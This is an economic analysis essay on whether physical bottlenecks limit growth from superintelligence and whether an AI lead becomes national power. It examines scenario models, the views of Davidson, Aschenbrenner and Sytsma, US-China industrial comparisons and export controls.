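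Workers displaced from cognitive occupations have to pass through unemployment before they can move to other occupations. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. The extreme scenario assumes that moving becomes much harder, because huge numbers of people would be looking for jobs that other employers had not yet created. In that scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 13 per cent of the labour force by 2030. Fewer than four in ten of the displaced workers have found work in other occupations by then, and the rest are unemployed. In the substantial scenario, about two thirds have moved.

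This is well below the "all move" case used for the higher ceilings, and it supports assuming little movement in the first few years. The model may even overstate this movement, because it assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns an experienced worker's full wage. But the cognitive group includes surgeons and schoolteachers, many of whom could do more physical work without changing jobs.

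The scenarios also depend on how quickly firms can build. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so firms would have to add buildings and machines worth nearly two years of GDP, almost all of them in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance on a world market and build in a year or two. But American buyers have recently waited two to four years just for large electrical transformers.

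We can see how much this matters by solving the model's equations with a smaller supply of capital. For simplicity, we assume every displaced worker finds a job immediately.

| Extra capital by 2030 | GDP above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| 67 per cent (the paper's assumption about supply) | 43 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 14 per cent |
| None | 5 per cent |

*Extreme scenario with full employment. In the last two rows machines become so expensive that firms give some automated tasks back to people.*

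Because the AI is equally capable in all three rows, most of the boom in the extreme scenario comes from construction and manufacturing on a scale that present suppliers could not manage. Growth of 15 per cent in 2030 would require both very capable AI and a way round the queues for power equipment and electricians.

### The data-centre boom and GDP

The three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, at the start, AI can affect 14 per cent of labour tasks and firms use it for a tenth of that work. AI is therefore involved in 1.4 per cent of all work, which would raise productivity by about 0.3 per cent. An effect that small is almost impossible to find in national statistics, so we can't yet tell from the American data for 2025 and 2026 which scenario we are in.

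The data can show whether physical shortages have begun to matter. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. This effect is separate from the productivity gain because it counts spending on construction and equipment, whether or not the finished data centres are useful.

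If physical bottlenecks were holding back the boom, spending would rise much faster than the amount built. Prices and wages for scarce inputs would increase, and data centres would take workers from other projects. The market for gas turbines and the pay of electricians in Abilene show signs of all this. But imports are a simpler explanation for the small effect on GDP. Most of the money goes on them, according to Furman. When an American firm buys a foreign-made server, investment and imports both rise, and the two cancel out in GDP. The 0.3 per cent would therefore be small even if builders could hire all the electricians they wanted.

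A better test would compare spending with the computing and power capacity that firms finish each year. If spending doubled but completed capacity rose by only a fifth, shortages would be the likely cause. This would be evidence about how hard it is to build more AI, not about whether a factory or hospital that already had superintelligence would run short of workers for physical tasks.

### The falling share of computers in income

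The share of income that goes to information technology has fallen, though economists sometimes describe it as flat. Jones and Tonetti report that the share paid to computers in American private business rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 per cent, while computing became vastly more plentiful. They take this as evidence for an elasticity below 1, which makes an input's share fall as the input becomes abundant.

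The fall in computers' share fits a world with bottlenecks, but we can't work out the elasticity or the pace of automation from its size alone, because it depends on both. Suppose effective computing rose only tenfold relative to output after 2000, and computers kept doing the same tasks. At σ = 0.3, their share would have fallen from 4.3 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. A fall to 3.0 per cent would imply a σ of nearly 0.9. Jones and Tonetti can explain the difference, because firms also gave computers many new tasks, which pushed the share back up.

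Statistics may also miss some computing, such as computing built into cars and factory machines. A rise in the share over the next few years would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that AI was taking over tasks faster than it was getting cheaper, or that shortages of chips and electricity had let the owners of existing data centres charge more. The price of computing would help distinguish the two, because only a shortage should make the same amount of computing more expensive.

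### White-collar jobs since April 2023

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. This looks like the start of the shift in the scenarios, with fewer people in cognitive work and more in everything else. The report mentions AI as a possible cause.

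Most of the new jobs in the rest of the economy would have existed without any displacement, because it gained more than six jobs for each white-collar job lost. The report also finds that employers mainly stopped hiring and laid off few people. The decline in white-collar jobs began in 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now, and higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could both have caused it. Jobs outside offices include nursing assistants and restaurant staff as well as electricians, so an ageing population or people eating out more could explain the growth there.

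Korinek and colleagues' model implies that AI use at its mid-2026 level lowers cognitive employment by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, compared with what it would be without AI, depending on how much of that use replaces people. With about 100 million Americans in cognitive occupations, that is 270,000 to 780,000 jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US put the shortfall from the pre-pandemic trend at 1.5 million jobs, so AI might account for between a fifth and a half of it. This estimate is rough because the two studies define their occupations differently. It also assumes that employers have already adjusted fully, so even the lower figure could be too high.

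Job counts can also hide the effect of automation, because automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

Relative wages are a better test of whether physical work is becoming the bottleneck. By 2030, AI raises wages outside cognitive occupations, relative to cognitive wages, by less than 1 per cent in the modest scenario, about 6 per cent in the substantial one and about 50 per cent in the extreme one. Pay rises around data centres are too local to count as such a change, since a single large project can cause them. If pay for electricians, mechanics and care workers rose faster than office pay across the country for several years, with no matching change in their qualifications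 or hours, that would be much harder to explain without a shortage of people to do physical work.

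## Judging whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in national power

A country could get much richer from superintelligence without gaining an edge over its rivals, because they might get richer too. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead argues that superintelligence will give whoever leads in it a decisive economic and military advantage.

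### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

He argues that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, would work on weapons day and night and could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Once they had solved robotics, factories run by robots could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and the economy could grow by tens of per cent a year. He thinks a lead of one to three years could decide a war even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its weapons. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might suffice.

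His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

The coalition won with equipment it already had, after its members had spent years manufacturing stealth aircraft and guided bombs and training people to use them. The war is good evidence of the value of a lead in working weapons, but not of how soon a country with only better designs would have such weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down, though he thinks a decisive advantage would not require technology near the limits of science. He also argues that power and construction will limit the largest AI training clusters more than chips will. If so, a rival that builds faster could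 catch up in AI itself.

The economic half of the claim depends even more on physical work. Aschenbrenner writes that within a decade at most, the leader's GDP would dwarf that of countries left behind. If the leader grew by 30 per cent a year and a rival by 3 per cent, the leader's GDP would grow about tenfold relative to the rival's in ten years. But growth of 30 per cent a year requires robots that can do most physical work, because without them the ceiling on output applies.

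### Two imaginary countries

We can see how much the ceiling matters by comparing two invented countries. Country A leads in AI and has 15 units of physical capacity, while Country B leads in industry and has 33. Each starts with cognitive work in proportion to its physical capacity, so their outputs are also 15 and 33. AI then multiplies A's cognitive work by a thousand and B's by ten. The table shows the results for both from the CES formula with α = 0.34.

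| σ | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 68 |
| 1 | 157 | 72 |

*An illustration with no trade, no new robots, no movement of workers and no gain from new ideas.*

At σ = 0.5, A can't overtake B however good its AI becomes. A's output can't exceed about 23, and B produced 33 before it had any AI. If every displaced cognitive worker in A took up physical work and none in B did, A would reach 34, well short of 48.

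A overtakes B once σ passes about 0.83. That is above the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that best fits the evidence for the first ten years, but within the range for several decades. So if physical capacity stayed fixed, a huge lead in AI would probably not, within a decade, make up for having less than half of a rival's industry.

A could also use its AI to get more output from its existing workers and machines. At σ = 0.5, it would need to raise their output by a factor of about 2.1 to match B. Cautious estimates of the gain from better-instructed workers and better-run firms range from 1.6 to 2.5 times, so A could catch up if B makes no such improvement. But B has AI too, and good advice on running a factory may not require the best model.

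### Who gains when A sells its AI to B

The illustration assumes that each country uses only its own AI. In practice, A's firms would want to sell to B, where most of the factories are. Suppose they sell B enough cognitive work to raise its gain from tenfold to a thousandfold. B's output then rises from 48 to 50 if σ is 0.5, or from 68 to 202 if σ is 0.9.

If several firms in A offer equally good AI, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price falls close to the cost of running the computers. Almost the whole gain then goes to B's workers and factory owners, because workers and factories are scarce. A single seller, with no rivals to undercut it, would keep the entire gain if it could charge each customer the full value of the service.

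| | A's income, σ = 0.5 | B's income, σ = 0.5 | A's income, σ = 0.9 | B's income, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 23 | 48 | 92 | 68 |
| Competing sellers | 23 | 50 | 92 | 202 |
| One seller | 25 | 48 | 226 | 68 |

*The same illustration, ignoring the cost of running the AI.*

At σ = 0.9, competition among A's own firms turns A's lead over B into a deficit of more than two to one. To keep the lead, A's government would therefore have to restrict or tax AI exports, even though A's firms could profit from the sales.

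Even if B's own AI is much worse than A's, it limits how much a monopolist can charge B. At σ = 0.5, if B has no AI, buying it raises B's output from 33 to 50, so a single seller could charge up to 17 units. If B has tenfold AI of its own, it can produce 48 without buying, so the seller can charge only about 2.4.

In a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones used the falling share of income paid to computers to argue that bottlenecks fetch high prices. If physical work is the bottleneck, countries that can do a lot of it are in a strong position. B could lose part of that advantage if A's firms used their profits to buy its factories, though B's government could still tax what those factories produced.

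### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the tenfold estimate for physical output, asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the leader in AI could come to dominate without fighting, just by growing faster.

The ratio between two countries' outputs stays the same when both grow at the same steady rate, but widens when growth keeps speeding up. Davidson imagines two countries on the same accelerating path, with the leader's output 50 per cent larger at the start. At 3 per cent growth, the follower is 14 years behind. If it is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, so its output is 128 times as large.

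A lead in AI may not become a lead in national power, because other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks America could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If America's output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. The comparison is weak, since Britain took four centuries and went only from about 1 per cent to 8. His other route is more realistic. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so they could form a bloc, although members might worry that some of them would later form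 a smaller bloc to outgrow the others.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and Davidson supposes that an abrupt end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a country whose output doubled every year or faster might accept that loss because it would soon recover, in about 19 months at yearly doubling. But if a country lost access to essential machines, its output would probably double more slowly until it learned to make them, so he may underestimate the loss. He also suggests that a country could cut its ties gradually.

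Davidson takes the third objection, diffusion, most seriously. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, and it is hard to stop a foreign firm from buying a robot and taking it apart. He also expects the need for physical work to speed up diffusion. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms would have a lot to gain by working with them. In his example, American superintelligence instructs German workers on how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany too, so most of the new industry would grow outside America even while America led in AI.

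This is a strong argument, and it applies most clearly when σ is low, because A's AI is then worth little without B's factories. It also means AI-directed human labour could strengthen the countries that supply the labour. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales.

One reader replied that copying might be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers working at human speed would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries might copy faster by using AI from whoever was in second place, perhaps six months behind. The reader thought that AI six months behind could be hopelessly uncompetitive during such rapid progress. Davidson agreed this was plausible but said other countries would have similar AI once software progress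 slowed. If industry still had years of growth ahead, those countries might then have time to catch up. The disagreement therefore depends on whether software keeps improving rapidly for longer than it takes to build a new industrial base.

AI can also spread through theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, with current security, AI companies can't stop governments from stealing their models, so a large lead in capability is unlikely to last. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft and wants American laboratories to tighten their security. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model widely and enough skill to improve it. In the two-country illustration, if country B could run A's AI at full scale, it would gain enormously at σ = 0.9 but hardly at all at σ = 0.5.

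Davidson also considers whether a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. These are vast, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. But he is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of them. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading to other countries. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for America and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

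### The value of a head start

Once robots can build robots, a head start in time becomes a lead in industrial capacity. If a robot-run industrial base doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times its original base when the rival starts.

| Robot doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
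| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

*The leader's industrial base when its rival starts, as a multiple of what it had at the beginning.*

Whether this is decisive depends on where the countries start. Suppose all of A's physical capacity doubled every year from 15 units while B's stayed at 33. A would match B after about 14 months and have 60 units after two years. If doubling took four years, roughly what Binder expects for the first doubling of electricity generation, a two-year lead would bring A to only about 21 units.

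The lead that matters for national power is a lead in capable robots. If country A had superintelligence two years before country B but needed those two years to develop a reliable robot hand, and B could copy the hand at once, A would have no head start in industry. But if A's AI designed the hand in months and B couldn't copy it, A would have the full two-year head start.

After B starts, the ratio between A and B stays the same if both double at the same rate, but their rates may differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules, which could shift power towards them. If A had 60 units and doubled every 12 months, and B had 33 and doubled every 10 months, B would catch up in a little over four years.

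### Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage

The research organisation RAND published the most developed model of such leads in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, because it concerns resources, whether or not the leader would use force.

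The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much computing hardware they have. When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and catches up. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

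Suppose the gaps in quality and use are equal, and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. If each also adds 10 per cent of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10 per cent a year and the lead fades. If each adds 30 per cent, both grow by 10 per cent a year and the lead widens. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so in the second case the ratio between the two countries' incomes grows faster and faster.

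A shortage of hardware slows this process because neither country can use more AI than its computers can run. But the shortage can also help the leader stay ahead, because it has more income to spend on data centres. Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but does not prevent it.

Nobody knows how strong most of these effects are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

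| Leader's initial head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24 | 34–38 | 39–46 |
| 6 months | 20–22 | 27–33 | 45–53 |
| 12 months | 20–21 | 23–34 | 46–57 |
| 24 months | 20–22 | 16–21 | 58–62 |

*Per cent of simulations after 20 years. The ranges cover slow and fast investment.*

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but barely changes how often the lead fades. According to Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap took a median of about 10 years to get there when AI improved itself and 14.5 years when it didn't.

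These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. He drew the values uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, and in this model any value above zero is enough to make the lead grow, so most of the simulations diverge. Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the 4,000 simulations reached that gap without it, almost all through reinvestment in hardware. The middle column is less alarming than it may look, because the leader in those simulations was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

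Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's access to chips and limit how much hardware it could build prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent with it. Weaker measures, such as keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, were much less effective.

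### Why the model needs AI that can replace people completely

In the base case, a unit of AI labour can replace a unit of human labour in any task. Sytsma takes this assumption from common definitions of AGI, such as the ability to perform every task that people can, and uses it to describe a world in which human labour no longer limits output. But human labour is the limit that matters before there are capable robots. The only bottleneck left in the model is hardware for running AI, such as data centres, so the model cannot represent a shortage of electricians.

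In an appendix, Sytsma replaces this assumption with a CES formula in which AI labour is an imperfect substitute for human labour. Additional AI then adds less to output while people still matter to production. This weakens the feedback from wider use of AI, so income gaps may open more slowly. Sytsma concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible, and that this effect disappears as AI labour becomes abundant.

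That last conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the weakening gets worse as AI becomes more abundant. We can see this by giving the leader 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, and the follower 10 times as much.

| Substitution between people and AI | Leader's effective labour per person, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| Perfect, as in the base case | 91 |
| σ = 2 | 61 |
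| σ = 0.5 | 1.1 |

*Calculated from the formula in Sytsma's appendix.*

At σ = 0.5, 100 times as much AI labour gives the leader only 10 per cent more effective labour. In that case, wider use of AI could never produce a 100-fold income gap by itself.

The leader could still pull away through better technology, which in Sytsma's model also makes human workers more productive, without limit. If superintelligence kept finding ways for each electrician to do more, the gap could keep widening even with a low σ. But if such gains run out, as in Kording and Marinescu's account of saturation, the lead from better technology is limited too. The model is therefore most useful for the period after robots can do most physical work, and it gives little reason to expect a decisive lead before then.

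The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and military power. If the leader's firms competed to sell AI to the follower, the follower's income would rise, but the simulations can't show this.

### Cyber operations, intelligence and planning

Some advantages need very little production. A cyberattack can disable machines a rival country has already built, and copying the software costs almost nothing. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking, even before the leader had used them widely. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats this as a real possibility, alongside the slower route of using superintelligence to raise industrial output.

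The ceiling on output has almost no bearing on such an attack. If a lead of a few months is ever decisive, this kind of attack is the most likely reason. But the disruption may be brief, because the defender can disconnect or repair systems, so the attacker also needs forces ready to exploit it. If the defender has nuclear weapons, the attack must be far more reliable. An attack that disabled 99 per cent of 300 nuclear missiles would still leave three. A government would have to be extremely confident in an untested method before relying on it.

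AI can also improve intelligence by finding patterns in satellite images and intercepted messages that human analysts miss. This requires no new satellites, but AI can't find what existing ones don't record. Better planning could put aircraft, fuel and spare parts where they are most useful. The gains could be large in a short war, since neither side would have time to build much. In a longer war, better planners would be little use without more equipment, like the extra pilots without planes in Amodei's example. Lavelle's essay for the Modern War Institute argues that if every side has AGI, victory may depend on who can turn its ideas into physical weapons.

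Missile defence shows how soon a lead in AI comes to depend on production. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says that a defender must now spend ten dollars for every dollar an attacker spends on missiles. It argues that a country with a lead in AI could reverse this by automating most of the design, integration and production labour that makes interceptors expensive. Defence would become cheaper than attack only if its cost fell more than tenfold. Even if AI made design free, that would be enough only if design made up over 90 per cent of the cost. Otherwise the country would also need much cheaper manufacturing, and enough factories to make the interceptors.

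### Bottlenecks as targets

Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. A country has to improve nearly every link in the chain to raise output a great deal, but an attacker can do serious damage by breaking only one. His example is someone maliciously using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

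Under the CES formula, losing most of an input can cut output far more than adding to it raises output. In a simple economy where electricity receives 5 per cent of income and σ is 0.3, ten times as much electricity raises output by about 2 per cent, while losing nine tenths of it cuts output by about 65 per cent. Real economies have reserves and can ration what is left, so the loss might be smaller, but the same low elasticity that protects B from being overtaken makes it vulnerable to sabotage.

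A is also vulnerable because its lead depends on data centres, power stations and transformers, which a rival could attack without having better AI. The country with more factories would also recover faster from physical damage. Buyers already wait years for large transformers, so damage to them could outlast A's head start in AI.

Rivals that expect to fall permanently behind have a reason to attack early. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that governments will consider sabotage and even military strikes to avoid being subdued by a country with better AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient, which would help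 deter attacks. For data centres, that would mean stocking spare transformers and training more people to install them.

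## Comparing the United States and China

The 15 and 33 units of physical capacity in the two-country illustration roughly match the American and Chinese shares of world manufacturing. The Economist puts China's share of manufacturing value added at about a third and America's at 15 per cent in a December 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times republished as *When China makes everything*. Value added is the value of manufacturers' sales minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. Unlike the countries in the illustration, the United States and China have allies, buy essential parts from each other and have AI models only months apart.

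Raw totals can mislead in either direction. The table shows China's total as a multiple of America's, before and after an adjustment.

| Measure | China as a multiple of the US | After adjustment | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 2.2 | 0.5 | Per person |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 | 2.1 | Add allies' robots to America's total |
| Electricity generated | 2 | 0.5 | Per person |
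| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 0.14 | 0.19 | Add chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |

*China has about four times as many people as America. The allies are the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada.*

### AI models and computing power

Every leading AI model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Evaluators disagree about what has happened since. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May 2026 a US government testing centre put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The gap depends on the kind of work, as DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but did worse in software and cybersecurity.

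Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a November estimate of six to seven months but warns that the gap could reach nine.

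The Next Web (2026) describes a much smaller gap. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. A 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The article also describes the lead as less than 3 per cent, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Many everyday questions are easy for both models, so the score is a poor guide to the hardest scientific and engineering work.

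America's lead in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. It forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that these rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. If the 10 per cent excludes them, counting them would raise China's share to about 13 per cent.

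A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, but the extra copies add little to output if physical work is the bottleneck. Suppose AI multiplies cognitive work 100-fold in America and 14-fold in China, a ratio of about seven to one that roughly matches the ratio of their computing power. With α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5, output rises to 1.51 times today's level in America and 1.46 times in China. With σ = 1, it rises to 4.8 times in America and 2.5 times in China.

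One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A war over Taiwan could therefore stop the growth of America's lead, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### Factories, robots and electricity

China's manufacturing includes flip-flops as well as electric cars, so not all of it would help build an AI economy or fight a war. But dollar values can understate how much China makes. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a set of actuators, the motorised joints that move a humanoid robot, cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. At those prices, a foreign factory that sold 100 sets would report more revenue than a Chinese factory that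 sold 250.

The Economist says that America and its European and Asian allies together can still out-manufacture China. To match China's third of world manufacturing output, America needs allies that produce another 18 per cent, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea together produce more than that. We should add their output to America's only if they would all supply one another in a crisis.

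According to IFR, Chinese factories installed 354,000 new industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total. That is more than twice as many as the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada installed together, which was about 170,000. American factories installed almost 38,500, Japan about 36,000, South Korea 30,000 and Canada 4,000. Germany installed just under 25,000, or 41 per cent of the EU's total, which implies about 61,000 for the whole EU. China also installed about four times as many robots as America for each dollar of manufacturing value added, so its size doesn't fully explain its lead.

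China's lead in humanoids is even larger, but few factories can use them yet. Chinese firms made 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). These firms still sell mainly to researchers, and China's economic planners have warned of a bubble. China's network of motor, gear and sensor makers may be the more lasting advantage, because they could also supply parts for better robots.

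Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people read too much into China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's. Qian's reasons are that China generates less per person, that industry uses almost two thirds of the supply, and that a shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese AI more than a shortage of power does. This is a good argument about AI, but industrial electricity matters more for physical production, and Chinese industry uses about 1.3 times as much electricity as America generates in total.

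### Workers and building costs

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates that 72 per cent of Chinese workers and 47 per cent of American workers have jobs that require physical presence. China has about 730 million workers and America about 160 million, so China would have about seven times as many people in such jobs. The estimate doesn't show how many are electricians or machinists and how many are cooks or delivery riders.

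The same percentages imply that AI could take over a larger share of work in America than in China. If we treat them as shares of income, set σ at 0.5 and assume that nobody changes jobs, unlimited cognitive work would raise output to 2.1 times today's level in America and 1.4 times in China. Epoch AI's task count puts the physical share of American work at 66 per cent, which would lower the American figure to 1.5. On either estimate, America's lead in GDP could grow even if the country gained no shipyards.

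Building costs in America are about twice those in Asia, which makes it harder to add factories. Global Times, citing TIME, reports that semiconductors cost about 40 per cent more to make in America than in the most competitive locations, and medicines 60 per cent more. By late 2025, investment in American factory buildings had fallen 6 per cent from its 2024 peak, while spending on AI rose sharply. Data centres may have drawn builders away from factories, as they drew electricians from housebuilders in Abilene, but the completion of subsidised chip plants could also explain the fall.

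### Magnets, robots and chips as leverage

When President Trump raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. The shortage briefly stopped some American production lines, and Trump backed down, according to The Economist, although some of the controls remain. An electric car contains only a kilogram or two of these magnets, but most electric motors in cars can't run without them. This is the best real example of a cheap input holding up far more valuable production.

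China has used similar controls against an American ally. On 6 January 2026, it banned exports to Japan of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, if they would strengthen Japan's military. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* (2026) that the rule may also affect Japanese carmakers and chipmakers. China has since banned exports of tunnel-boring machines, which could delay construction in India, according to ETV Bharat's *China Imposes Export Controls On Legged Robots, Related Technologies* (2026).

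On 30 November 2026 China announced that exporters of high-performance legged robots would need licences from 29 December. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026) lists the criteria, and a robot that meets any one of them needs a licence. They include a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour and the ability to work at 55°C. The rule also covers powerful joints designed for these robots.

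The hardware rule exempts most two-legged robots, though some headlines described the controls as a curb on humanoids. HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* quotes an industry expert who expects a limited effect, since exporters can still get licences and many Chinese robot dogs are too small to be covered. Citi's analysts also saw no immediate effect on the humanoid supply chain, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

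The controls on knowledge could matter more. They cover four kinds of software and ten technologies for all legged robots, including humanoids, and one of the ten is dexterous hands. If Chinese engineers built the first reliable hand, their government could use these controls to slow its spread to other countries.

America's main controls are on chips. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and still bans sales of the most powerful ones. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes how Chinese firms got around the ban by renting computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to try to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that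 gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Smuggling has also weakened the chip controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Four years of controls have left China with far fewer chips than America, yet its models are only months behind.

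The magnet controls worked faster because carmakers need new magnets for every car, and production stops when their stocks run out. A data centre can use the same chips for years, so a ban on new chips only slows its growth. But buyers can prepare for a second magnet shortage by building up stocks, opening mines and redesigning motors, so the threat should weaken over time.

Robot parts fall somewhere in between. On Morgan Stanley's figures, buying actuators outside China would add $36,000 to the cost of each robot. A robot that could replace a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would earn that back in about seven weeks, so the extra cost would hardly matter once robots were that capable. The difficulty would be getting enough actuators, since suppliers outside China are small and The Economist says that American start-ups struggle to do without Chinese motors and magnets.

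### Artillery shells and the time it takes to expand output

The war in Ukraine shows that a rich alliance can be slow to increase production of even a simple product. The Economist points out that artillery shells are not sophisticated, yet Russia has had the advantage in them for years, partly because raising production takes time. Ukraine's allies are far richer than Russia and already knew how to make shells, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain the delay. They needed more explosives, machine tools and trained workers.

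However, part of the delay occurred because governments were slow to sign long contracts, without which manufacturers had little reason to build new plants. Better planning could have saved that time. Ukraine also made up for some of its shortage of shells with cheap attack drones, showing how substitution can become easier over a few years. China would gain from this substitution because the Chinese firm DJI has 70 to 80 per cent of the world market for civilian drones, and many military drones use the same kinds of parts.

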